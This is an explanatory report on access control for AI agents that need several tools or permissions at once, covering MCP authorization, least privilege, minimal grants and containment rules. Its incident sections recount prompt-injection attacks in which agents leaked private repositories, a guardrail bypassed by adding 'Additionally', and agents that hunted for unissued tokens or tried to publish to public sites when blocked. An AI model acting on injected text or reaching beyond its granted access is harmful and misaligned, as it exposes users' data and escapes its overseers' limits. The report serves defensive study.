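# Access control and containment when AI agents need several tools or permissions at once

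## What it means for an agent to need several permissions at once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, to finish a task that a person has set. Each action involves a resource that belongs to somebody. Access control means deciding who may do what with such resources, and its basic concepts apply to agents as they do to people. A *permission* is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading one repository. A *grant* is a decision that gives an agent one or more permissions under stated conditions. A *credential* is the token or key the agent uses to exercise the grant.

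An agent often needs more than one permission to finish a task. For example, an agent that is allowed to read code but has no machine to run it on cannot test it. An administrator or the user then has to decide which permissions to grant together. This is harder than judging each permission separately, because some permissions are useless without others, and some that look harmless alone are dangerous in combination.

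### From request to effect

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the host, gives it a description of each available tool. To use one, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host sends this request to a tool server, which carries out the operation and returns the result as text for the model to read, and the cycle repeats. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) assume that models are unreliable judges of their own authority. They describe the division of labour as "the model proposes". The surrounding system still has to establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the action and enforce that decision, and the model's choice to call a tool is only an input to the decision.

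Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out its access rules. A first request without a token gets a 401 error, usually with a list of the scopes (named bundles of permissions) that the server requires. The client, the part of the host that talks to the server, sends that list to an authorization server, which asks the user for consent where necessary and issues a token. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the tool server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for that server. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server returns a 403 error and should name the missing scopes. A token for one server doesn't work at another, so a task that spans three protected servers needs three tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that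 these relationships may cross several organisations.

A request can therefore fail in several places:

- The host can stop it before it leaves, by asking the user or by running an automated check.
- The authorization server can decline to issue a token.
- The tool server can reject the call, and so can a gateway, a proxy that some deployments put in front of their tools to inspect traffic.
- The service behind the tool server can refuse, because the tool server has to present a credential of its own there.

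That last hop still relied on custom code when South (2025) surveyed the field in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. In July 2026, Microsoft advised that downstream services re-check every call and not rely on the agent's software to have done so. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this rule complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. Real deployments fall short of it. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a tool server that runs as a local process picks up whatever credentials it finds in its environment.

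An agent may need several permissions for one task, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from internal records. The assistant needs one authorization to read the records, another to disclose them to an outside processing service, a third to share the draft with a reviewing agent, and a fourth to send the result.

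### Whose access the agent uses

A credential gets its authority either from a user, who delegates part of their own access, or from an organisation, which gives the agent its own account. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, observe that in both cases the authority is fixed when the credential is issued and is not visible to the planner, which picks the agent's next action.

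An agent that borrows a user's access tends to get more than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that logs in to the code-hosting site GitHub with a user's classic access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository, but the token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A grant's *reach*, which some writers call its blast radius, is the full set of operations it lets its holder perform, whether or not the task needs them.

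The identity an agent uses also determines who is accountable for its actions. When an agent logs in as its user, the service's records do not distinguish between them, so South wants a form of delegation in which the agent proves what the user allowed and remains identifiable as itself. In Microsoft's experience, teams often never decide whether an agent acts as itself, as the user or as some mixture, and they find out during an incident that the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it. Identity also affects how refusals are handled. Under Model Context Protocol rules, a client acting for a user should respond to a missing scope by asking for more access, while a client acting on its own behalf may give up immediately.

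An agent can act for a user with credentials that are separate from the user's own. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine in which the agent's code runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the machine gets a narrower token for each session, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

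### Joint, separable and sequential needs

An agent can need several permissions for a task in three ways. The need is *joint* when the agent can't produce the result without all of them. It is *separable* when each permission yields something useful on its own, and *sequential* when the agent needs each one at a different step.

The release task, an invented example that recurs throughout this report, contains all three. A software team asks an agent to prepare a new version of its product, an AI model so large that tests must spread it across eight GPUs (the processors on which most AI software runs). The agent reads the project's public issues and a private repository, runs the tests on the GPUs, and publishes a release note.

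| Permission | Step | What it yields alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public issues | 1 | A list of bugs that users reported |
| Read the private repository | 2 | A list of changes to the code |
| Use eight GPUs | 3 | Nothing without the code |
| Publish the release note | 4 | Nothing without a finished note |

The first two permissions are separable, since a draft based on either list is less complete than one based on both but still useful. The GPUs are a joint need in the strictest sense, because the agent must hold all eight at the same time to get any test result. The code and the GPUs are also a joint need, since the tests require both, but the agent doesn't have to hold both permissions at once. After it copies the code to the test machines, it can lose access to the repository and still run the tests. The agent has no use for the publishing permission until step 4.

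These labels depend on what the team counts as a result. If the team will accept only a published note backed by a full test run, all four permissions are joint. If it will accept a draft for a human to finish, the agent can deliver something with just one permission. Whoever decides on access has to know which result the requester wants, and requesters seldom say.

Three allocation rules address these needs. Under *all-or-nothing allocation*, the agent receives every permission or resource it requested, or none of them. Under *partial allocation*, it receives some of them and may start or continue with those. *Stepwise allocation* is a form of partial allocation in which the agent requests each permission when the task reaches the step that needs it. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "all-or-nothing systems" to mean computers that isolate users from one another, usually except for public libraries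 open to every user.) In the release task, an all-or-nothing grant would include permission to publish from the start, before the agent had read its first issue, while a stepwise grant would withhold that permission until the tests had passed.

MCP combines two of these rules. If a single operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all in one refusal, because revealing them one at a time makes the client seek authorization repeatedly. For later operations, the client requests more scopes as it needs them, which the specification calls step-up authorization. It should request the new scopes together with those it requested before, so its access grows with each step unless something else reduces it.

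### Availability and containment

Two outcomes matter in judging any of these choices. *Availability* is the share of legitimate tasks that finish, and how long they wait. *Containment* means keeping the effects of an agent's unintended actions within set bounds. Containment alone is trivial to achieve by giving the agent no permissions, as is availability alone by giving it an administrator's password. Zhou and Zhang also point out that an agent may finish a task by going outside what the user delegated, so a finished task does not prove good behaviour.

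Containment limits what an agent can do, whereas a supervisor watches what it does and steps in. Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. In May 2026 it reported that better models and safeguards had reduced the likelihood, but that the potential damage grows with every expansion of access. A year earlier, the company would have rejected giving its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of the report such access was routine.

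Unintended actions have three main sources. The first is *prompt injection*, in which text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form. An agent that opens a web page or a bug report also reads any instructions a stranger left there, and if it follows them, it acts with its user's access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an agent that followed a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository, read its user's private repositories, and published them. The release task is open to the same attack because anyone can write a public issue.

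A user can also introduce an injection unknowingly. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the person the agent was supposed to obey, so nothing marked it as an outsider's.

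Resistance to injection attacks is improving, but unevenly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated check on their actions, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with a comparable check in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The attacks were fixed and had been developed against an older Claude model. Attackers who can keep adapting succeed more often. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts.

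The second source is ordinary mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

The third source is harder to spot, because the agent is pursuing the user's goal by means nobody approved. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for tokens that nobody had given it for this purpose. Another failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Both agents did this after something blocked their normal path, so a refusal meant to contain an agent can itself trigger this kind of behaviour. Anthropic lists a fourth possible cause, a model with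 a goal of its own, and recommends blocking the action in all four cases.

It is hard to say how often serious cases occur. Anthropic re-graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, Claude Code caused harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damage to a production system. The figure was 2.4% where an automated check approved the actions. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

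### Least privilege and the unfinished plan

The standard rule for limiting such damage is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They stated the rule informally and offered it as a warning sign for designers, not an absolute law. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes, their wording does not guarantee that a job has only one least set.

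Automated software often had excessive permissions even before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% held more privilege than they needed. But developers can at least work out in advance which permissions a conventional program needs, because its code fixes which operations it can call. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language and works out the operations as it goes. Zhou and Zhang list this first among the difficulties of agent access control, noting that the plan is often incomplete when someone grants the authority and that the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results.

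A fixed permission set is then either too broad or too narrow. One that covers everything a general-purpose agent might be asked to do exceeds what any single task requires, and one that fits a single task doesn't suit the next. In the GitHub case, a token limited to reading one repository would have stopped the reported attack, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. According to Microsoft, teams usually start an agent with a broad read-only role, and when the job grows to include repairs, someone grants a wider role than intended and never revisits it.

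*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) disputes that the set must stay a guess. It argues that organisations settled for broad roles only because nobody could recalculate a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can compute the permissions when it assigns the work, and no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that does not exist. The argument is strong when a task's wording determines the operations, but the release task meets that condition only in part. Its text names the repository, the GPUs and the release note, but if one of the public issues turns out to concern a bug in a second private repository, nobody could have learned that from the original request. For such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising a limited exploration, in which the agent looks for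 an adequate plan within the access it already has, and treating any expansion as a separate request.

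## Working out which permissions a task needs

To grant an agent the least access that will do, someone first has to work out what that is. The work has four steps:

1. List the plans that would produce an acceptable result.
2. List the operations that each plan requires.
3. Find the grants that cover those operations.
4. Compare the reach of those grants and choose one.

Someone who starts at step 3 can do the rest perfectly and still grant more than the task needs. People may be tempted to start there because an agent that asks for access usually has a plan already.

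### Why the plan comes first

Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with two plans for their report-writing assistant. In one, the assistant works through the approved records on the user's own systems. In the other, it collects more data and uploads it to an outside analysis service. Suppose either plan would produce a good enough report. An administrator who sees only the second plan will find that it fails if it loses any one of its permissions, and will wrongly conclude that the task needs them all, when only that plan does.

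According to Zhou and Zhang, the agent should look for a plan that meets the quality threshold and requires only permissions it already has. In notation, this is A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set available under the current grant. If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang would compare them by the access and disclosure each involves, and by cost and user effort. If none does, the system can propose a specific expansion of the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask the user for clarification.

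The permissions a task needs depend heavily on the quality threshold a plan must meet. In the release task, the agent could wait for eight GPUs on the team's own cluster, or it could send the private code to an outside testing service that has GPUs free now. If the current grant covers only the cluster, only the first plan meets the condition. But if the release is due tonight and the cluster is busy until Thursday, the first plan isn't adequate, and the team has to consider the second. Some plans are also hard to rank, such as when one needs sensitive local files and another discloses data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting a set of adequate plans with their trade-offs in those cases.

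Agents do not reliably make such comparisons themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often chose a tool with more privileges when one with fewer would have done. Parkinson and colleagues cite figures showing that 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios. They propose that the planner consider privilege while it is choosing its steps.

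### Covering the plan's operations

Once there is a plan, its operations have to be matched to what the services offer. Services seldom offer permissions one by one, and their scopes overlap. Suppose that in the release task the code-hosting service has four:

| Scope | Read issues | Read code | Publish note | Also allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | Yes | No | Reading unpublished security reports |
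| Publisher | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Maintainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changing code |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changing code, deleting the repository |

The agent can read the issues and the code with Reader, Maintainer or Owner. To publish, it needs Publisher, Maintainer or Owner. A grant is sufficient if it includes at least one scope from each list. Mathematicians call such a selection a hitting set. A hitting set is minimal if removing any scope would leave a list with no scope selected. The minimal hitting sets here are Reader with Publisher, Maintainer alone, and Owner alone.

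Owner is still a poor choice, because it allows everything that Maintainer does and more. A *minimal sufficient grant* is one that lets the task finish, where no other grant that does so allows only some of the same operations. Owner fails this test, while Maintainer and Reader with Publisher pass. These two are *incomparable*, because each allows something the other doesn't. Reader with Publisher exposes the security reports, and Maintainer lets the agent change the code. The choice between them depends on whether the team worries more about a leak or about damage.

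### When there is no single least grant

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xin Xu measured how often this happens with real services, using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions authorise which calls. The data covered 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and other services, and 23,852 methods (callable operations) from 517 Google APIs. Of the Google methods that require a scope, 46% accept more than one, and some accept as many as 73.

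There is no public record of what deployed agents do, so Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. Each Google task covered all the methods of one resource, and each Graph task covered a small group of neighbouring endpoints (the addresses that accept calls). On Google, 3.2% of 2,822 resource tasks had no unique minimal sufficient grant. On Graph, 29.8–33.3% had none, depending on the type of account, though the top of that range comes from only 24 tasks. Xu relates the gap to Google's finer scopes. These percentages describe the two catalogues, and a company could meet the problem more or less often depending on what its agents do.

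Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is one of the tasks with two minimal grants:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

The first grant is about half the size of the second, but it allows more than twice as many changes. An attacker who hijacked the agent would have more ways to damage the data warehouse with the first grant and more places to read from with the second. (Xu inferred which methods change something mainly from the type of web request, which may be why even a read-only scope has 61 methods counted as making changes.) Other Google grants show similar conflicts. Xu compared grants by operations, changes, services reached and access to administrative functions, and two of these measures gave opposite rankings for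 28.7% of Google's incomparable pairs.

A vendor's risk rating doesn't always show which minimal grant is narrower. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. Two minimal grants for the task of listing and creating permission grants are both rated 4, although one gives access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11. The widest gap Xu reports on Google is for managing projects in Firebase, its app-development platform, where one minimal grant gives access to 248 operations and another to 12,247. An agent could therefore hold a grant that meets the definition of minimal but is almost fifty times as broad as the alternative.

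Vendors could remove these cases by adding new scopes. When two grants both cover a task and neither contains the other, the task lies in their overlap, so a scope limited to that overlap would be smaller than either. Xu thinks this is realistic when the missing scope falls between a coarse permission and a fine one in the same area, but less realistic when it would have to span services that the vendor keeps separate.

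Until then, somebody has to choose which permissions to grant, and that may well be a model. Xu tested six frontier models on 285 Graph tasks. For each task, a model saw the minimal grants mixed with larger ones that would also work, in random order and without labels, and had to pick the one that added the least authority. Across 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time but the narrowest grant on offer only 74.1% of the time. Different priorities could explain some of the other picks, but not the 22.1% of decisions in which another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

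In a separate test where every option was minimal, models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when Xu told them how many operations each grant allowed. In both tests, models chose from a fixed list of sufficient options. A deployed agent writes its own request, so it can also ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right given how much the operation counts helped the models.

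### Computing a grant from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the last two steps of the procedure. It sits between an agent and the services its user has connected, such as Gmail and Slack. It uses each service's public documentation to build a table of the calls each scope allows. It then ranks one scope below another if the first allows a subset of the second's calls.

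When the agent submits a plan, a solver chooses the scopes to grant by solving an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight c(v), the number of calls the scope allows. The solver minimises the sum of c(v)·x(v) over all scopes, subject to the chosen scopes covering every call in the plan. This is the weighted hitting-set problem. For scopes the user has already granted, the solver fixes x(v) at 1 and finds the addition with the smallest total weight. The user then approves or refuses the result.

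A simpler method is to choose the narrowest scope for each call and combine them. Zhu and colleagues reject this because many calls have several possible scopes (24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods do), so the best choice for one call may not be best for the whole plan. The simpler method may still work well in practice, since in Xu's generated Google workflows, choosing the narrowest option at each step reached the minimum for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

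The solver scores each scope by the number of calls it allows and picks the scopes with the lowest total, so its answer is only as good as those scores. If two chosen scopes both allow a call, the solver counts it twice. Suppose two scopes allow ten calls each, but only twelve different calls between them. Their total is 20, so the solver would prefer a single scope that allows the same twelve calls and three more, which scores 15, even though the pair allows fewer calls. Counting calls also puts having fewer methods ahead of limiting the power to change things. With Xu's BigQuery figures, the solver would favour the grant with 286 methods, even though that grant gives more power to change things. The count also ignores whose data a call touches. Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more methods than its general scope for reading events, so it ranks as more sensitive.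 Developers can substitute another score, but they have to know that they are making a choice.

Still, calculating the permissions works better than asking a model to choose them. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the plan and the table of scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. The proprietary models, which included GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and the two open models did so 20–34% of the time. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT 5's grants allowed 12% more methods on average than the solver's, while the grants from Qwen 3, an open model, allowed more than twice as many as the solver's. The full system slowed the agent by only 1–6%, not counting the time users took to respond.

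Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allow 50 methods when 32 would have covered its tools. The interface advertised read-only functions, but the scopes allowed the connector to change and delete emails.

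MiniScope lets the agent choose the plan, even though its designers don't trust the agent. If an injected instruction adds a step to the plan, the solver computes the minimum permissions for the altered plan. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains instructions to delete the message after replying and to add this step to the plan. The agent adds it, and the user gets a request for permission to send and delete mail. The user then has to notice that replying doesn't require deleting anything. If the user had already granted that access for an earlier task, no new request would appear.

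Even a perfectly chosen set of scopes can allow more than the task needs. MiniScope takes its scopes from OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to connect an account. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that these scopes cover types of operation rather than the particular operation a task needs. For example, an agent that has to post in one Slack channel typically gets permission to message anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues could narrow this permission by reading the recipient from the plan, but they leave this step optional because they fear users would approve such detailed requests without reading them.

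### Removing tools to see what breaks

An experiment can show whether a plan includes more access than the task requires, which a solver can't determine. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) remove a tool from an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can reset, and run the task again. They define a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, keeping the other available tools the same.

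In one of their cases, which resembles the release task, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find the cause of a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. When the researchers removed the tool for reading cloud files, the success rate fell from 93% to 5%, and without the tool for creating issues it fell to 8%. Removing the terminal made no measurable difference. The agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs, but without it, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage. An administrator working from usage records might well have kept the terminal, which is among the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

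With 47 tools, there are about 140 trillion possible subsets, far too many to test. PRISM runs 512 experiments per benchmark, concentrating on small tool sets, high-risk tools and cases where the outcome is hard to predict. It trains a model on the results to estimate the success rate with any subset. It then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven on average, and gives each role its own set of tools. When a new task arrives, a router assigns it a role based on its description before the agent starts.

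Luo and colleagues tested this on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks. They measured reach as the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could get to from the most useful starting tool by feeding one tool's output into the next.

| Method | Tasks finished | Tools allowed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Roles inferred from call records | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
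| Hand-written policies | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools by 78.3% and reach by more than five-sixths. The share of tasks finished fell by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Roles inferred from call records did badly on both reach and task completion, because they left out tools that agents needed but seldom used and kept dangerous ones that agents used often.

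These impressive figures come from simulations in which the tools' responses vary less than in production, and from models as old as GPT-4o. On the benchmark with the most tools, success was 71.3% and reach 23.6%. The method also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Because a role serves a whole class of tasks, it will usually include something a particular task doesn't need.

Removal tests are also easy to over-interpret. *Aletheia* (2026) applies them to the permissions requested in coding agents' rules, removing one at a time and rerunning the task. If the task still succeeds, that permission was unnecessary while the others were present, but removing all such permissions at once may still make the task fail. For example, if an agent needs to read logs and can do so through either the terminal or cloud storage, it can work without one of those permissions but not without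 both. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, since agents sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. PRISM does better because it also tests small sets of tools directly, though its predictions for sets that keep only 20–40% of the tools are right 81.4% of the time.

### Asking a model, or training one

The easiest approach is to let a model read the task and write the permissions itself. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. The model is given the instruction and the environment, and writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions for each task, and automated tests showed whether the agent could finish the task under the policy and whether attacks succeeded.

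Frontier models often left out permissions that the task needed and, in the same tests, granted access that was sensitive or that the task never used. Making a model more cautious or more generous would fix only one of these errors. More reasoning didn't help either. It made each model fail more consistently in its own way, with some settling on broad policies that exposed too much and others on tight ones that broke the task. This looks very different from the 99.0% in Xu's experiment, probably because Xu's models chose from a list of grants that all worked, while these models had to produce the list.

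Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job in two. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This reduced successful attacks for every model they tested. It also raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% among models that tended to grant too few permissions.

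Training is another option, but it needs examples of correct permissions, and these are scarce. A record of a successful run shows which files an agent opened, but not which ones it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes its examples from Agent Skills, packages of instructions and code that tell an agent how to do a certain type of work. Because a Skill describes the steps, it indicates the tools and files each step requires.

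The researchers turned Skills into concrete tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher model followed the procedures, delegating some steps to subagents (helper agents with their own permissions) and stating what each could access. A second check removed faulty runs, leaving 2,871 of 4,413 as training examples. The examples did not include the procedures, so the trained model had to infer the permissions from the task. On a benchmark for managing subagents, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved as follows:

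| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks finished | 45.0% | 56.6% |

Precision here measures how much of the granted access was appropriate to the subtask. In one task, a subagent had to examine two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image directory and three tools, while the trained model gave it the two images, their metadata file and one tool. The written procedures seem to matter, because file precision reached only 38.3% when the researchers withheld them from the teacher.

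However, a written procedure can itself include more than the task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published Skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, included actions the user's task did not require. A model trained on such Skills without filtering could learn to take those unneeded actions too.

Training can also teach an agent to use less of the access it has. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) set limits for each task on six kinds of authority, such as writing data or reading secrets, and penalised a small model for exceeding them. Excess use fell from 4.56% of test runs to 0.79%, and the share of runs that finished safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These results come from the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two finished about 86% of runs safely, compared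 with 97.63% for the best. Tu and Tu treat this training as an addition to enforced permissions, which is sensible because training doesn't change what the agent is able to access.

### What each kind of error costs

All these methods make mistakes. A missing permission can stop an agent from finishing a task, as happened when Luo and colleagues removed the tool for reading cloud files. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents on a standard set of terminal tasks under increasingly strict limits on network access, file access and administrator rights. It found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model, and notes that agents encountered each limit only as an ordinary software error. The limits were not tailored to individual tasks, so the results show the effects of blunt restrictions, and a well-chosen minimal grant should do less harm.

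Granting too little causes the greatest loss when a task needs all of its resources at once. If the release agent gets only seven of the eight GPUs it needs, it can't run the tests, and the seven sit idle.

Excess permissions do no harm until something goes wrong. Zhou and Zhang observe that a normal run can leave them unused, so a test that checks only whether the task finished will miss them. Luo and colleagues ran 486 prompt-injection cases, and the agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them with full access and in 6.1% with PRISM's roles. The remaining failures were mostly in tasks that needed write access, where no method of trimming permissions could have helped.

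Administrators hear about missing permissions from annoyed users within the hour, but may not hear about unnecessary ones until there is an incident, which pushes them towards granting too much. That pressure is lower when missing permissions are easy to add later, because administrators can leave uncertain ones out of the first grant. For example, when PRISM can't tell which of two roles fits a task, it grants only the tools that both roles share and asks the user to confirm the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

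## Checking what the permissions can do together

Permissions that a task needs can still be dangerous in combination, so somebody has to check the set as a whole. In the release task, an administrator who considers the permissions one at a time will find a good reason to approve each. The issues are already public, the agent has to read the private code to describe the changes, and it has to publish the release note somewhere. But if the administrator approves all three permissions, a stranger who files a bug report may be able to get the private code published. Removing unused permissions won't prevent this, because the leak uses only permissions that the task also uses.

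### How an agent published a private file

The security firm Noma demonstrated such a leak on GitHub in July 2026. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service in which a team writes instructions in plain language and an AI agent follows them when something happens in a repository. The agent had permission to:

- read the title and body of an issue when someone assigned it;
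- read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones;
- post a comment in reply.

Levi opened an issue in a public repository, worded like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The issue included a request for the contents of a private repository's README file (its introductory page). An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. Levi needed no credentials or access to the organisation. The repositories were Noma's own, so nobody lost real secrets.

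The attack needs all three permissions because the agent gets the instruction from the issue, takes the data from the private repository, and sends it out in the comment. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma didn't think a code patch could fix the problem and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had described much the same attack fourteen months earlier, on a user's own agent. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent followed instructions contained in one of the issues. It read the user's private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one that revealed the user's salary and plans to move to South America. All the tools were genuine and worked as designed.

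Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow". Even for a careful user, confirming calls one by one has the same weakness as approving permissions one by one. Reading a private repository looks harmless when the user is asked to confirm it, but the danger comes from the text the agent read before and the pull request it will open afterwards.

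Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This would have stopped both attacks, but it would also block the release task, whose issues and code are in different repositories. The rule also covers only repository tools, so an agent that handles email could follow instructions in a message and email out the contents of one private repository without breaking the rule.

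### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A better rule would describe what each permission contributes to an attack, whichever tool it belongs to. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

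The third ingredient, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. A tool that can make any web request provides one, because the address it requests can contain the data. Loading an image is enough, and so is showing the user a link to click. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the specific route the data took. That works for a product whose tools the vendor chose, but it doesn't help users who connect tools from several makers through MCP, because no single vendor controls the combination.

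The trifecta covers only theft, and a hijacked agent can also delete files or send phishing messages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- *Untrusted input*: it can process material that an attacker might have written.
- *Sensitive access*: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
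- *Power to act*: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the permitted pairs with an assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them. Each pair breaks the attack at a different point:

| Pair the assistant keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive access | It can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |
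| Untrusted input and power to act | It has no real inbox, for example because it runs in a test environment |
| Sensitive access and power to act | It reads mail only from trusted senders |

These pairs suit different products. The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant may visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. A research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material whose authors the company trusts, which requires a record of who wrote what. This condition is hard to meet because private repositories often contain code copied from outside.

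If a request needs all three properties, the agent can't work autonomously. It must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, which means human approval or some other reliable validation. In the GitLost case, the organisation could have limited the agent to public repositories, had a person approve its comments, or started the workflow only for issues written by its own staff.

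Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, provided the switch is one-way. For example, an agent can browse the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Closing the browser would not be enough, because the text from the web stays in the agent's context and an instruction in it can take effect much later. A session therefore keeps its properties after the access that caused them has ended. For the same reason, the agent can't regain its outside connection once it has read internal data. Meta describes the switch as disabling communication, but the power to act also includes changing state, so the agent's access to internal systems must also be read-only.

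### What the rule leaves out

Willison welcomed the rule, but in an update to a post in his series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) objects that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and power to act as "safe". An agent with both may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers every system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without sensitive access can write and communicate freely, but only where the damage would be small, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

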